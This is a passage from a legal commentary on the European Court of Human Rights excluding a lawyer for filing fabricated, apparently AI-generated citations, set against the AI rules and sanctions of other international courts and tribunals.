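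The penalty was much harder to predict. The lawyer is the first person publicly known to have lost the right to appear before the Court over fabricated citations, and the 2017 warning was about systematic misuse. A careful reader of the rules might have expected the Chamber's president to refuse the observations or, at worst, to remove her from the case.

So the objection has some merit, but only against the choice of penalty. It will be weaker for the next lawyer, who can read about this case. The Court could answer most of it by publishing a few examples of conduct that may lead to exclusion.

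### The Court as injured party and judge

Kyprianou also complained that the judges he had offended were the ones who tried him. The European Court of Human Rights agreed, for two reasons.

The Grand Chamber had two grounds for doubting the Cypriot judges' impartiality. The first was the roles they had played, regardless of what they felt. They had been the target of a lawyer's remarks, and they then decided to prosecute him, found him guilty and sentenced him. The Grand Chamber called this a "confusion of roles between complainant, witness, prosecutor and judge", which would make any observer doubt their impartiality. The second was their personal conduct. They used indignant language, wrote that he had "deeply insulted" them, and in effect declared him guilty before asking what he had to say. All this took place on a single day, with short breaks.

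In the Romanian case, the Chamber had nearly all of these roles. The lawyer's errors wasted its time, it established what she had done, and it argued for her exclusion. But it did not make the final decision, which is an important difference from the Cypriot case.

How much the President's involvement helps depends on what he did. He leads the institution the lawyer harmed, and he presumably worked from a file the Chamber had prepared. In *Kyprianou*, the Grand Chamber accepted that a higher court can sometimes repair an unfair trial, but the Cypriot Supreme Court had not done so, because it simply upheld the conviction. By the same logic, to repair any unfairness, the President would need to have examined the evidence and the lawyer's comments himself. Rule 44D requires him to give reasons, so the lawyer should be able to tell whether he did.

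The nature of the fault also makes bias less of a worry. In *Kyprianou v. Cyprus Concurring Opinion*, Bratza and Pellonpää (2005) agreed that Kyprianou's doubts about the judges were objectively justified, but added that such doubts would not always be justified. They did not accept that the Cypriot judges were personally biased. The British Government, which intervened in the case, argued that a different judge is unnecessary when nobody could dispute the facts or that they amount to contempt. That a judgment was invented is a good example of such a fact, since anyone can search HUDOC and see that the judgment is missing.

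This argument works for the errors but not for the penalty, because an annoyed judge and a calm one could differ on whether the circumstances were exceptional and whether they deserved two years. The published account shows no sign of anger, and its sharpest word is "understatement". The lawyer could also comment in writing and then reply to the comments of others, whereas the Cypriot judges gave Kyprianou a few minutes to say why they should not punish him.

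Under Rule 44D, a different Chamber could probably have drafted the proposal, so that the judges who lost time were not the ones who asked for the penalty. But seven more judges would have had to study the file, taking up more of the Court's time when wasted time was already part of the complaint. That may be more justified when the facts are in dispute than when the lawyer has admitted most of them.

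Rule 44D also gives the Government concerned a chance to comment on whether the lawyer should be excluded, and in this case that Government was her opponent. It is odd to ask one side in a lawsuit whether the other side's lawyer should be excluded. The Government may have useful information, and the lawyer was able to answer its comments. But a Government that often loses to a particular lawyer has an obvious interest in seeing that lawyer excluded, and the Chamber should discount its views accordingly.

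### No appeal

The lawyer cannot appeal. A request to restore her rights would go back to the President, who need not review the original decision.

Article 6 guarantees that a court will decide a dispute about a person's civil rights at least once. Both dissenting opinions in *Angerjärv and Greinoman* accepted that it does not guarantee an appeal, but Judge Krenc thought that Estonia had still broken Article 6 because the two lawyers could not challenge their removal before any court.

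At Strasbourg, the question is whether the President acting alone counts as a court. He is a judge, he receives comments from both sides and he gives reasons. But he also runs the institution and rules on a proposal from his colleagues, and the Court's own definition of "Court" in Rule 1 does not include him when he acts alone. If he counts as a court, the lawyer has had her one judicial decision, but if he is closer to a head of administration, nobody independent has reviewed the exclusion.

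In 2017, the Estonian bar asked for a right of appeal. Estonia's Minister of Justice defended the absence of one, arguing that an appeal would start a second dispute about the lawyer's behaviour alongside the main case without helping to decide it. This is a reasonable argument about removal from a single case, but it has little force when applied to a general exclusion, which already involves separate proceedings and affects the lawyer long after the original case is over.

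The Estonian affair also shows that an outside body can view the same conduct differently from the judges. The judges had described the two lawyers as dishonest, incompetent or irresponsible, but the bar's disciplinary court then closed both cases. The bar may have been protecting its members, or the judges may have overreacted to lawyers who challenged them.

The weakest part of the procedure is probably the lack of an appeal. No court sits above Strasbourg, but a panel of its own judges who had no part in the case could review exclusions, much as a five-judge panel already filters requests for referral to the Grand Chamber. There have been so few exclusions that the extra work would be trivial.

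### Anonymity and the missing reasons

The Court kept the lawyer's name out of its announcement, which makes the penalty lighter. In *Angerjärv and Greinoman*, the Estonian Government made the same point, arguing that the removals could not have damaged the lawyers' good name, because the decisions were not public. Naming the Romanian lawyer would have added a punishment that lasted well beyond the two years the Court thought the fault deserved, because the name would have stayed searchable online.

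The argument for naming her is that future clients might want to know. They have a real interest, but the exclusion deals with the main danger, that she will file more unreliable observations in Strasbourg. Her bar should decide whether clients in Romania need a warning.

Withholding the reasons is harder to justify. Other lawyers need the reasons to learn how many errors are too many, whether admitting the use of AI helps, and what the Court expects lawyers to check. Scholars and bar associations need them to judge whether the Court followed its own standards. The Court can publish reasons without publishing a name, and often does. One of the cases in the Registry's survey, about a lawyer in Austria, appears as *R.W. v. Austria*.

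Removing the name might not be enough here, because details such as the quoted passages could reveal which application was involved. But the Court could leave those details out, and a text with some gaps would still be much more useful than a two-page summary that does not bind the Court.

### The applicants and the lawyers who act for them

The exclusion protects applicants as well as the Court. A person who complains of torture or unlawful detention may get only one chance to answer the Government in writing, and a lawyer who fills that answer with invented case-law wastes it. The Tallinn Court of Appeal said in a 2013 ruling, described in *Angerjärv and Greinoman*, that litigants normally bear the risk of choosing a bad lawyer, but that the court must protect them from a manifestly incompetent one, even if they chose the lawyer freely.

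Excluding a lawyer can also harm applicants. When the Estonian court removed the second lawyer, his client, a company, complained that it had to pay for a replacement, that the case had taken longer, and that nobody had asked for its views. Estonia's Supreme Court had held in 2004, in an administrative case, that a court must hear a party before removing that party's lawyer. Rule 44D contains no such requirement. The applicants in the Romanian case kept their other representative and may have seen the comments, so the omission probably did them little harm. Any other clients the Romanian lawyer had in Strasbourg were worse off, since they could lose a lawyer they trusted because of a document in somebody else's case.

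Applicants who remain before the same Chamber might also worry that the judges who found their lawyer's work so poor may still have to decide their complaint. The Court presumes that judges are impartial until someone proves otherwise, and criticism of a lawyer is not criticism of the client. Still, the Chamber would be sensible to let the remaining representative file clean observations, if it has not already done so.

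The risk of a chilling effect is harder to assess. Human rights work often pays badly. Imanov claimed €17,786 for legal services and expenses in three levels of Azerbaijani courts and in Strasbourg, and the European Court of Human Rights awarded him €2,000. This is only one award, but a lawyer who expects to recover sums like this has a strong reason to save time with AI and little money to pay someone to check the result. Some lawyers might decide that the work is no longer worth the risk of a sanction.

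But the lawyer only needs to check what she files. Looking up the citations is quick. Reading the judgments takes longer, which is a real burden in a €2,000 case, but lawyers had to do this before AI too. The duty to check every "argument" that came from an AI tool is more likely to deter people, because it is vaguer. A lawyer cannot be sure when she has finished, and she may fear exclusion over an argument that is merely weak. The President excluded the Romanian lawyer over numerous errors, many of them easy to detect, so this fear seems exaggerated for now, and published reasons would help to calm it.

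The danger is greater in countries where the authorities use professional discipline against lawyers they dislike. After a visit to Azerbaijan in 2019, the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights noted that most of the lawyers recently disbarred or suspended there had worked on politically sensitive cases. The bar in such a country might use a finding from Strasbourg that a lawyer had behaved unprofessionally to disbar her. She could then complain to the Court, which in *Imanov* required "particularly weighty reasons" for disbarring a lawyer in such circumstances. But Imanov waited almost six years for his judgment after applying to Strasbourg.

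## How the Strasbourg Court deals with AI in filings and in its own work

The European Court of Human Rights does not seem to have had a rule on AI that the lawyer could have looked up. The September 2025 edition of its rules includes eleven practice directions, in which the Court's President gives detailed instructions on subjects such as anonymity, compensation claims and the recusal of judges, but none is about AI. The revision announced in July 2026 deals with former Registry staff. As of early December, the Court was not known to have issued any notice on parties' use of AI since the exclusion.

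In May 2026 the Registry told a Council of Europe drafting group that none of the Court's judgments so far concerned AI as such. The Registry's slides are in the Council of Europe's *Compilation of presentations of speakers in the exchange of views* (2026).

The European Court of Human Rights' practice direction *Written pleadings* (2003), which the President last amended in 2014, is the closest thing to a rule on citations. It requires margins of at least 3.5 cm, text of at least 12 points, numbered paragraphs, a summary if the pleading is longer than 30 pages, and a reference for every annexed document or piece of evidence. If a pleading does not meet these requirements, the president of the Chamber can ask for a new version, and the Court may treat the original as not properly lodged. The practice direction has no requirements for case-law citations, not even a standard format, so the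 Court cannot use it to send back a pleading that cites an invented judgment. For that, the Court has to use its more general powers over misleading submissions.

The European Court of Human Rights' practice direction *Institution of proceedings* (2003) does not require applicants to cite any cases, but a chatbot asked to write the application form will probably include some anyway.

The Court helps people find genuine case-law. Besides HUDOC, it runs a free website with analyses of its case-law by Convention article and by theme. The Registry updates the site every week, and it has been available in Romanian, Turkish and Ukrainian since early 2025.

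### What checking by hand would cost

The Court allocated 31,800 applications to its judges in 2025, 10% more than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). It decided 38,573, so the backlog shrank. It has 46 judges and about 750 Registry staff.

Single judges disposed of 27,488 applications, or 71% of those decided, which is about 110 per working day. Fabricated citations in these applications probably go unnoticed most of the time. They seldom matter, because a late complaint is inadmissible whatever cases the applicant cites.

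Citations matter more once the Government has notice of the application and the parties argue about the law. The 2024 figures give a rough idea of how much work it would take to check them at that stage. The Court gave Governments notice of 9,832 applications that year. It handled 4,579 of them through a computer module for repetitive cases, which need little legal argument. That leaves about 5,250. If the applicant in each case files observations with 40 citations, and looking up the name, number, date and paragraph takes a minute and a half per citation, each document would take an hour. The total would be 5,250 hours, a year's work for about three people. Reading the judgments to see whether they support the argument might take a day per document, which would be a year's work for 25 people.

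These estimates are probably too high, because applicants with similar cases often share one set of observations and Registry lawyers have to read much of the cited case-law anyway. But the estimates leave out the Governments' observations, which can also contain fabricated citations.

The Court could avoid most of this work by checking a random sample of each document's citations. If six of 40 citations are to cases that do not exist, looking up five at random gives a 58% chance of finding at least one of the six, and looking up ten gives an 85% chance. Ten lookups take about 15 minutes, so checking all 5,250 documents this way would take less than one full-time job. A document with as many errors as the Romanian lawyer's would be very likely to fail, and the Registry could then check the rest of its citations.

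AI may also increase the number of applications by making them so easy to write. As of early December 2026, neither the President nor the Registrar was known to have commented publicly on AI-written applications. In the Court's *Q&A with President Guyomar and Registrar Tsirli*, a live session in early 2026, they discussed AI only as a tool for the planned online application form. Applications about dismissed Turkish officials are a more obvious cause of the recent growth in applications, so that growth is not evidence of AI use. Guyomar said more than 7,000 of them had arrived since mid-October 2025.

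A campaign to flood the Court with applications could now use a chatbot to word each one differently, which would make them harder to sort. During the Covid-19 pandemic, a French professor who opposed the country's health pass set up a website where visitors filled in a form and received an almost identical application to send to the Court. One stated aim was to clog up the Court. Nearly 18,000 applications arrived, and staff could group them easily because they looked the same. In *Zambrano v. France* (2021), the Court rejected the professor's own application as an abuse of the right to apply. Most of the other applicants never sent in a valid form.

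### The Council of Europe's drafting group

The group that heard the Registry's presentation in May 2026, CDDH-TE, belongs to the Steering Committee for Human Rights (CDDH), where the Council of Europe's member States discuss, among other things, how the Convention system works. The Council of Europe's *The system of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2025) records a June 2025 conference at which the CDDH's chair, Krista Oinonen, announced the group's two subjects, new trends in litigation before the Court and the Court's use of new technologies. The group has to produce a report by 2027, according to Laurent Pettiti, a Paris lawyer who spoke at its first meeting on 11 and 12 May.

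The first day was mostly about the Court's own technology, though two speakers discussed lawyers' use of AI. The second day was about mass applications, cases with many parties, and armed conflicts.

Pettiti argued that a human must always check AI output and that the lawyer alone is responsible for the content and rigour of submissions to the Court. The Chamber held the Romanian lawyer to much the same standard six months later. Pettiti also wanted lawyers to explain to clients how they might use AI and to obtain informed consent where necessary. This is stricter than the CCBE's advice, which is that lawyers need to tell only clients who are likely to have reservations. He did not propose requiring lawyers to declare AI use to the Court.

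Jan Spoenle, a German judge speaking for a working group of the European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), another Council of Europe body, reported signs of growing "shadow use" of public chatbots, mostly by lawyers but also by judges. The CEPEJ's guidelines advise courts to be aware of how the parties use generative AI, which is hard to do without asking them or checking their filings.

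### The Registry's own tools

Klaudiusz Ryngielewicz, who directs the Registry's filtering and support services, told the group that the Court distinguishes AI from automation (software that follows fixed rules). Automation currently does far more of the work than AI. Staff answer a series of questions, and the software fills in one of 2,300 templates. The module for repetitive cases calculates the compensation and generates the text of the judgment from what the lawyer enters.

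The Court uses AI for fewer tasks, and some of the tools are still at the testing or planning stage.

| Tool | Task | Human control |
|---|---|---|
| Machine translation, in testing since 2022 | First drafts of translations | A professional translator corrects the draft |
| Chatbot, in testing | Searching the Registry's internal documents on procedure | Not described in detail |
| Security software | Watching the Court's network for attacks | Limited, since it can isolate a system faster than an analyst could |
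| Online application form, planned for 2027 | Translating and summarising applications, sorting complaints, helping applicants fill in the form | A Registry lawyer compares the result with the file before a judge sees it |

The first version of the online form will resemble the paper one, and the Registry plans to add AI gradually. Its developers also use AI to write code.

Under the Registry's guidelines, AI may assist judges but not replace their decisions, the Court must be open about using it, and the data must stay in France or elsewhere in Europe. At a March 2026 meeting with lawyers and non-governmental organisations, the Court similarly promised mandatory human oversight and no automated decisions, according to ECHR-CPT.

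Ryngielewicz said the translation software handles simple texts correctly but does not render concepts from the Court's case-law precisely or consistently. The Registry therefore treats its output as a draft for a qualified person to correct, as the Romanian lawyer should have done with the output of her AI tool.

Whether AI will stay out of the judges' work is less clear. The European Court of Human Rights states in its annual report that it is exploring AI "strictly for administrative and organisational purposes". But Ryngielewicz described a planned platform that would direct each application to a single judge, a Committee or a Chamber, supply the Registry's lawyers with case-law, and prepare draft decisions almost automatically from the collected data. AI tools now under development would do part of this. A judge would still decide, but Guyomar explained in the live session that in single-judge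 cases the judge mainly decides whether to follow the Registry's proposal. With about 110 such decisions a day, a mistake in a draft could easily get through.

Veronika Fikfak, a professor at University College London, raised this problem with the group. She said that people who supervise software tend either to accept its suggestions without thinking or to dismiss them automatically. She also mentioned a plan for a chatbot that would use the Court's case-law to answer legal questions for judges and Registry lawyers. Ryngielewicz described only the more limited chatbot for internal documents, so it is unclear how far this plan has progressed.

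Fikfak had two objections to a case-law chatbot that apply even if the technology improves. On some subjects, such as slavery, the Court has decided only a handful of cases, so the software has little material to draw on. A chatbot may also report the outcome of a case without the particular facts that explain it. She recommended testing how staff actually use such tools before introducing them, publishing an assessment of their effect on human rights, and telling each applicant whether AI played a part in the case. The Registry's guidelines, as Ryngielewicz presented them, do not extend to notifying each applicant.

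### Options for a filing rule

The President of the Court could regulate parties' use of AI with a short practice direction. If it added a requirement on citations to the existing list for written pleadings, the president of a Chamber could send back observations that did not meet it, as is already possible when the margins are too narrow.

The rule would need to treat applicants without a lawyer differently. Most write to the Court only at the application stage, since they should normally have a representative once the Government has been notified of the case. They may not read English or French, the languages of most judgments on HUDOC. For many, a chatbot may be the only help available. Guidance for judges in England and Wales makes the same point, according to the New Law Journal's *Chatbot & AI guidance refresh for judges* (2025).

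A verification statement would require the lawyer to sign a sentence confirming that she has opened every cited judgment and that it supports the argument. This would take almost no time or money, remind her of the duty at the right moment and make a later penalty easier to foresee. It would also cover every false citation, so nobody would have to prove that AI was involved. But a lawyer who does not check her citations may also sign the statement without much thought. A signed promise could frighten people without a lawyer, and those who cannot read the judgments could not keep it honestly. For them, it would be better to note on the application form that they do not need to cite cases and that chatbots sometimes invent cases.

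Mandatory disclosure of AI use would help the Registry decide which documents to check more closely. But translation tools and text editors now often contain AI, so most honest lawyers would have to answer yes, and the answer would soon be of little use. It would also not show whether anyone had checked the text. According to Mondaq's *Apparent obligation on litigation parties to disclose use of AI*, there is some logic in treating litigants without lawyers differently, because lawyers already have a duty not to mislead the court. In Strasbourg, however, applicants without lawyers might fear that admitting to AI use would count against them. Requiring disclosure only when a judge asks for it avoids most of these problems. The Irish High Court has adopted this approach, according to Irish Legal News' *High Court practice direction imposes verification requirement on use of generative AI*.

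Requiring links to HUDOC would be more useful. A lawyer who has to paste a working link next to each citation must at least open the page, and she cannot link to a case that does not exist. The Registry and the other side could then check the cited paragraph in seconds. A link does not prove that the judgment supports the argument, but the Court could also ask lawyers to quote the relevant sentence. The main drawback is that some genuine decisions are not on HUDOC, so lawyers would need to be able to attach a copy instead. The requirement would make no sense for a prisoner who writes by hand and has no internet access.

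Automatic checks at filing would save the Court the most time. More than 18,000 representatives send documents through its electronic filing system. Software could pick out the application numbers, compare them with HUDOC and send the lawyer a list of problems before anyone at the Court reads the document. Charlotin, who keeps a database of court decisions about AI hallucinations, has built such a reference checker. Ryngielewicz warned that the cost of AI is rising steeply and comes out of the Court's own budget, but matching numbers against a database needs only ordinary automation.

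Such a check would still miss real judgments that contradict the argument, and lawyers might mistake a clean result for proof that their citations were sound. It would also wrongly flag some unpublished decisions.

Registrar Marialena Tsirli said in the live session that applicants will not be able to submit the future online form until they have met all the formal requirements. If a suspicious citation also blocked submission, a false alarm could make an applicant miss the four-month time limit, which normally stops running only when the applicant sends a completed form. Pettiti reminded the drafting group of *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), in which the Court criticised excessive formalism over electronic filing. The form should therefore warn applicants about a citation it cannot find but still let them submit.

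## AI-drafted submissions before other international courts and tribunals

Unlike Strasbourg, the Caribbean Court of Justice has a rule on the use of generative AI in court proceedings, which dates from 14 February 2025. The court hears final appeals from several Caribbean countries and disputes under the treaty of the Caribbean Community, a regional bloc. Adrian Saunders, its President at the time, set out the rule in a three-page practice direction, *The Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools in Court Proceedings* (2025).

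Lawyers there may use AI to draft submissions, summarise arguments and do basic research. They must verify every AI-generated citation "independently", using reliable sources. The Strasbourg Chamber described the Romanian lawyer's duty in almost the same way 21 months later. Any court that considers chatbots at length will probably reach the same rule, so the similarity is not evidence of influence.

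The Caribbean judges can also ask a lawyer whether she used AI, which passages it influenced and how she checked them. A sensible lawyer will therefore keep notes, such as the date she opened each judgment and the paragraph she read. A judge could ask to see these notes, and a lawyer who had checked her references could use them to prove it. In Strasbourg, the Chamber had to infer from the errors that the lawyer had not checked some of her references.

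The direction is stricter about evidence. Nobody may use AI to write a witness statement or to rephrase what a witness said, even to improve the style. A party may use AI for an exhibit only with permission, which the court gives only in exceptional circumstances, and must name the tool and its version.

The direction's ban on users putting confidential information into "open source" AI tools seems confused. A lawyer can run an open-source model on her own computer, where nobody else sees the data, while many closed-source chatbots send everything to their operators. The judges probably meant tools open to the public.

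The penalties are also an odd fit for fabricated citations. The direction mentions costs orders against "the offending party" and rejecting a document or reducing its "evidentiary weight", but an invented judgment has no weight to reduce. If "party" means the client, the client would pay for the lawyer's mistake. The direction restates lawyers' professional duties but does not mention excluding them or reporting them to their bar, though the court may have other rules for that.

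### The EU courts in Luxembourg

The Court of Justice of the European Union, which consists of the Court of Justice and the General Court, has written a good deal about AI, nearly all of it for its own judges and staff. Its *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Charter*, adopted on 26 January 2026, covers the tools that the institution develops or uses. Staff must check the accuracy of AI output "in each case" and label unverified AI text before passing it to anyone else. The person who produces a document remains accountable for it.

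Most of this would make a decent rule for lawyers, except the labelling requirement, which has the same weakness as the CCBE's exception for recipients who know a text is unchecked.

The Court of Justice of the European Union seems to have no rule for parties on AI-drafted submissions. Its web page *Artificial Intelligence* describes an innovation lab set up in 2019, a strategy adopted in 2023 and a charter, but gives parties no instructions. The advice to lawyers listed in its *Texts governing procedure* deals with matters such as interpreters and videoconferences.

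Searches for fabricated citations before the two courts found none, but some may have gone unreported, because judges who find an invented case can leave it out of the judgment without disclosing the incident.

The EU's Court of Justice could exclude a lawyer under Article 46 of its rules of procedure for filing fabricated citations. One ground for exclusion is conduct incompatible with "the requirements of the proper administration of justice". The Romanian lawyer's conduct would fit that ground well, because the Chamber found that she had harmed the administration of justice in Strasbourg.

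The judges must hear the lawyer and the Advocate General, a member of the court who gives an independent opinion on the case. They then make a reasoned order, which takes effect immediately. The President suspends the case so that the client can find another lawyer. The court can later withdraw the order.

Article 46 protects the client better than Strasbourg's Rule 44D because it provides for a suspension of the proceedings, which Rule 44D does not. But it is a much weaker sanction against the lawyer, because it excludes her only from "the proceedings", meaning one case, and she could bring another the next day.

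The Court of Justice can also write to the authorities that oversee the lawyer at home, normally her bar, and must send her a copy. She might then claim immunity, but would probably fail. Article 43 protects lawyers for what they say or write "concerning the case or the parties", which arguably covers a citation in a pleading, but Article 45 lets the court waive immunity if doing so will not hinder the proceedings. The power to report lawyers would also have little point if the authorities could do nothing.

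The EU General Court mainly hears cases brought by individuals and companies against EU institutions. Its *Rules of procedure of the General Court* (2015) contain a provision with the same title, "Exclusion from the proceedings", in Article 55. In cases brought directly before it, the court works with an Advocate General only if the case is difficult enough. Under the consolidated rules (EU General Court, 2024), the judges must hear any designated Advocate General before they decide on an exclusion.

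The Strasbourg exclusion does not prevent the Romanian lawyer from appearing before the Court of Justice in Luxembourg. Under Article 44 of that court's rules, lawyers prove their status with a certificate that they may practise before a court of a Member State. She still has her Romanian licence, and she could plead in Romanian, which is one of the court's languages.

The Unified Patent Court, which several EU States set up to hear patent disputes, has a slightly wider power. Under its Rule 291, reproduced in IPPT's *Rule 291*, it can also exclude a representative from a case for breaching the court's code of conduct. This is unusual because in most member States, according to Bird & Bird's *A guide to the UPC and the UP*, only professional bodies can sanction lawyers and patent attorneys.

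A code of conduct can avoid arguments about whether careless research offends the dignity of the court. The patent court could add a sentence to its code requiring representatives to open every judgment they cite, and a breach would then be a ground for exclusion. A search found no fabricated citations in submissions to that court either.

### A finding of intent in Qatar

The closest parallel to the Romanian case comes from the Qatar International Court and Dispute Resolution Centre (QICDRC). Despite its name, it is a national court. It hears mainly commercial disputes, and its judges come from several countries.

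A lawyer before the Qatar International Court filed submissions that cited non-existent authorities. According to Mondaq's *Qatar International Court Issues Procedural Directive Regulating the Use of Artificial Intelligence*, the judges held that the lawyer had breached the duty of candour to the court. They also found that the citations were intended to mislead them, so the conduct was more than professional negligence and amounted to intentional misconduct that obstructed the administration of justice.

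The Strasbourg Chamber made no such finding, and one is hard to justify in a typical AI case, because the fact that a case does not exist is weak evidence of what the lawyer believed when she cited it. A lawyer who trusts a chatbot usually thinks the cases are real, so she cannot be using them to deceive. A court might still find deception on other grounds. By signing a submission, a lawyer arguably tells the judges that she has read the cases in it, and she knows whether that is true. She may also give evasive answers when the judges ask where the cases came from.

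The distinction could matter to a lawyer's bar association, because the CCBE's honesty principles would cover the conduct found in Qatar but do not clearly apply to the Romanian lawyer.

The QICDRC called its judgment the first of its kind in the Middle East and North Africa. The judges looked at how courts in England and Wales, the United States, Canada and Australia had dealt with the same problem. These are all national courts, and there were hardly any decisions from international courts to consider. The QICDRC later issued a directive on the use of AI in litigation, and the European Court of Human Rights could still do the same after its own case.

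### The United Nations tribunals

UN employees bring disputes with the organization to the UN Dispute Tribunal and can appeal to the UN Appeals Tribunal. Searches found no AI-fabricated citations at either tribunal. But the Appeals Tribunal has dealt with forged documents, and its judgment is a guide to how it might treat a citation to an invented case.

The appellant in the United Nations Appeals Tribunal case *Olexandr Maruschak v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) was a former security officer with the peacekeeping force in Lebanon who represented himself. The Dispute Tribunal found that he had filed forged documents and ordered him to pay 500 US dollars in costs. Because he had abused the judicial process, it also refused to rescind the decision he was challenging, even though that decision was unlawful.

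The appeal judges agreed about the abuse. However, according to the tribunal's own summary, *2025-UNAT-1529* (2025), they held that the forgery was no reason to leave an unlawful decision in place, and sent the case back for the Dispute Tribunal to decide on a remedy. They also thought 500 dollars was too little. The Dispute Tribunal had set such a small sum because it was already punishing him by refusing to rescind the decision.

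The judges therefore treated the abuse separately from the merits. They reasoned that a person who behaves badly in court can still be right about the case, so the penalty should be financial. This reasoning is even stronger for AI-fabricated citations, because a person who relies on a chatbot may have been merely careless, whereas forgery is deliberate.

Costs orders are also one of the few penalties that work against people who represent themselves, since they have no law licence to lose. But a costs order against a represented party has the same drawback as the Caribbean one, unless the tribunal can make the lawyer pay it.

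### International arbitration

In arbitration, the parties agree to have arbitrators, instead of a court, decide their dispute. Companies use it for cross-border contracts, and foreign investors use it to bring claims against States. An arbitral tribunal exists for one case only, so it cannot exclude anyone from future cases.

A tribunal can exclude a lawyer from the case before it. In April 2026, the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), a World Bank institution, published an order in a claim by American real estate investors against Panama. One of the investors' lawyers worked at a firm that had hired the presiding arbitrator as an expert in a different arbitration. At Panama's request, the tribunal excluded that lawyer until the arbitrator's work for her firm ended, as reported in Mealey's *Tribunal Excludes Attorney From Arbitration Until Case With Arbitrator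 Ends* (2026).

The order shows that arbitrators can remove counsel, but the reason was a conflict of interest, not misconduct. A tribunal might hesitate to remove counsel as a punishment, especially since the client chose the lawyer and would have to brief a new one. It is easier to make the party at fault pay more of the costs.

A search for fabricated citations in arbitrations between investors and States found none. But many arbitrations are confidential, so an incident could easily remain private.

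In the best-known incident involving AI and arbitration, an arbitrator based key parts of an award's reasoning on authorities that an AI tool had invented. Gleiss Lutz's *When the Arbitrator Uses ChatGPT & Co* reports that the Québec Superior Court set aside the award on 22 April 2026 in *ARIHQ v. Santé Québec*. According to A&O Shearman's *Artificial intelligence in international arbitration*, the court held that an arbitrator who delegates the decision to AI breaches the autonomy that the parties exercised in choosing that particular person to judge their dispute.

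Judges in most countries cannot annul an award just because the arbitrator got the law wrong, since the parties have accepted that risk. The court's reasoning avoided this difficulty, because an objection that the arbitrator did not really decide the case is about procedure, which courts do review.

An award would be harder to annul if a lawyer had supplied the invented cases and the arbitrator had believed them, because the arbitrator would have made the decision personally, though on false information. The other side would need to catch the error during the arbitration, while the tribunal can still act on it.

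Charlotin's database lists what seems to be the same award under "International Arbitration", with the name *Osman Medical Centre v. Santé Québec*. The label is doubtful, because Santé Québec is the province's public health agency and the dispute looks entirely local. Counts of international arbitration incidents taken from the database may therefore be too high unless the individual entries are checked.

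Freshfields' *International arbitration trends in 2026* suggests that arbitral tribunals could require parties to certify that a human has checked their submissions. Freshfields also wants a standard "materiality threshold", the point at which AI stops being a mere aid to efficiency and contributes to the substance. This threshold could help decide when a party must disclose its use of AI, but it would not help with citations, because one invented case can matter a great deal even if AI did nothing else in the document.

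Arbitrators can at least adopt such a requirement quickly, because they usually settle the procedure with the parties at the start of each case. A certificate would add one paragraph to the first procedural order.

### Courts without a bar

When a lawyer cites invented cases, a national court can normally report her to a bar that knows her, applies rules the judges understand, and can stop her from practising. International courts have no equivalent bar, because the lawyers who appear before them come from many countries with different professional rules. A lawyer's home bar may also not respond to a report, as happened with the Iași Bar.

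Some people who appear before these courts are not supervised by a bar. At the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, certain university teachers may plead, and Article 47 applies the exclusion rules to them too. If a professor filed fabricated citations, the Court could exclude him from the case, but it might have to write to his university instead of a bar.

The International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and similar offences, has gone furthest towards solving this. It has its own code of conduct for counsel, enforced by a disciplinary board. Counsel can respond to the complaint and take part in the proceedings. Penalties range from an admonition to a permanent ban, and include fines of up to €30,000 and suspensions of up to two years. The Romanian lawyer's two-year exclusion matches the longest temporary suspension available there.

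The ICC's system also addresses two of the objections to Rule 44D, because its code defines misconduct in advance and the judges whose time a lawyer has wasted do not propose the penalty. Strasbourg could copy this, but a standing disciplinary board would be a lot to set up and run for a court that is known to have excluded two lawyers from all its cases in eight years.

The Extraordinary Chambers in the Courts of Cambodia (ECCC), which the United Nations and Cambodia set up to try leaders of the Khmer Rouge, had an easier solution because they were part of the Cambodian court system, which had a local bar. Under the ECCC's Rule 38, *Misconduct of lawyer*, the judges could sanction or refuse to hear a lawyer who obstructed the proceedings or abused the process, but only after a warning. They could also refer the matter to the lawyer's professional body. A foreign lawyer whom the Cambodian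 bar disciplined could appeal to the ECCC's Pre-Trial Chamber.

Requiring a warning before a penalty makes sense for a lawyer who shouts or causes delays, because he can stop. It suits fabricated citations less well, since the damage is done by the time anyone notices, but it would still let a lawyer withdraw the document and file a corrected one.

By contrast, Obreja found no rule in 2019 on excluding States' lawyers from the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which settles disputes between States. The omission is understandable because States choose their own representatives, and removing one could cause a diplomatic incident. A search found no ICJ guidance to parties on AI. The judges changed their rules in December 2025 only to let the public read parties' reports on their compliance with the court's interim orders, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *The ICJ's New Rules on Provisional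 Measures Reports* (2026).

The ICJ probably needs such powers less than the Strasbourg Court does. It hears few cases, and each State's legal team has the time and incentive to check the other side's citations, whereas governments before the Strasbourg Court have thousands of applications to answer between them. A State caught relying on an invented judgment before the ICJ would also lose credibility with the judges, which may be a worse punishment than a fine.

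The Inter-American Court of Human Rights had no disciplinary rules for lawyers either when Obreja compared the courts. Article 59 of its rules let it give a party extra time to correct incomplete or illegible evidence, and ignore the evidence if the party failed to do so. The same approach would suit fabricated citations quite well, although the rule was written for things like bad photocopies and a judgment cited in argument is not evidence. It would resemble the power of a Chamber's president in Strasbourg to order a corrected version.

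Obreja's comparison leaves out the African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights. The ECOWAS Court of Justice, which hears human rights complaints from West Africa, has a provision on lawyers' misconduct. Article 31 of its rules, quoted by IHRDA, covers a lawyer whose conduct "towards the Court or a Judge" is incompatible with the Court's dignity. This wording fits insults better than bad research. A lawyer who cited invented cases in a polite submission would have a better defence there than at the EU courts in Luxembourg, where harm to the administration of justice is a separate ground.

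In the table, "none found" means that a search produced nothing, and a dash marks a question that no search covered.

| Court or tribunal | Guidance to parties on AI | Fabricated citations | Measures available |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights | None found | Yes, 2026 | Refuse submissions; exclude a lawyer from one case or from all cases |
| EU Court of Justice and General Court | None found | None found | Exclude a lawyer from one case; the Court of Justice can also inform the home authorities |
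| Unified Patent Court | — | None found | Exclude a representative from one case, including for breach of its code of conduct |
| International Court of Justice | None found | — | No rule on excluding counsel |
| International Criminal Court | — | — | Disciplinary penalties up to a permanent ban |
| Inter-American Court of Human Rights | — | — | No disciplinary rules in 2019; could disregard defective evidence |
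| African Court on Human and Peoples' Rights | — | — | — |
| ECOWAS Court of Justice | — | — | A rule on conduct incompatible with the court's dignity |
| Caribbean Court of Justice | Practice direction, 2025 | — | Costs orders; reject a document or give it less weight |
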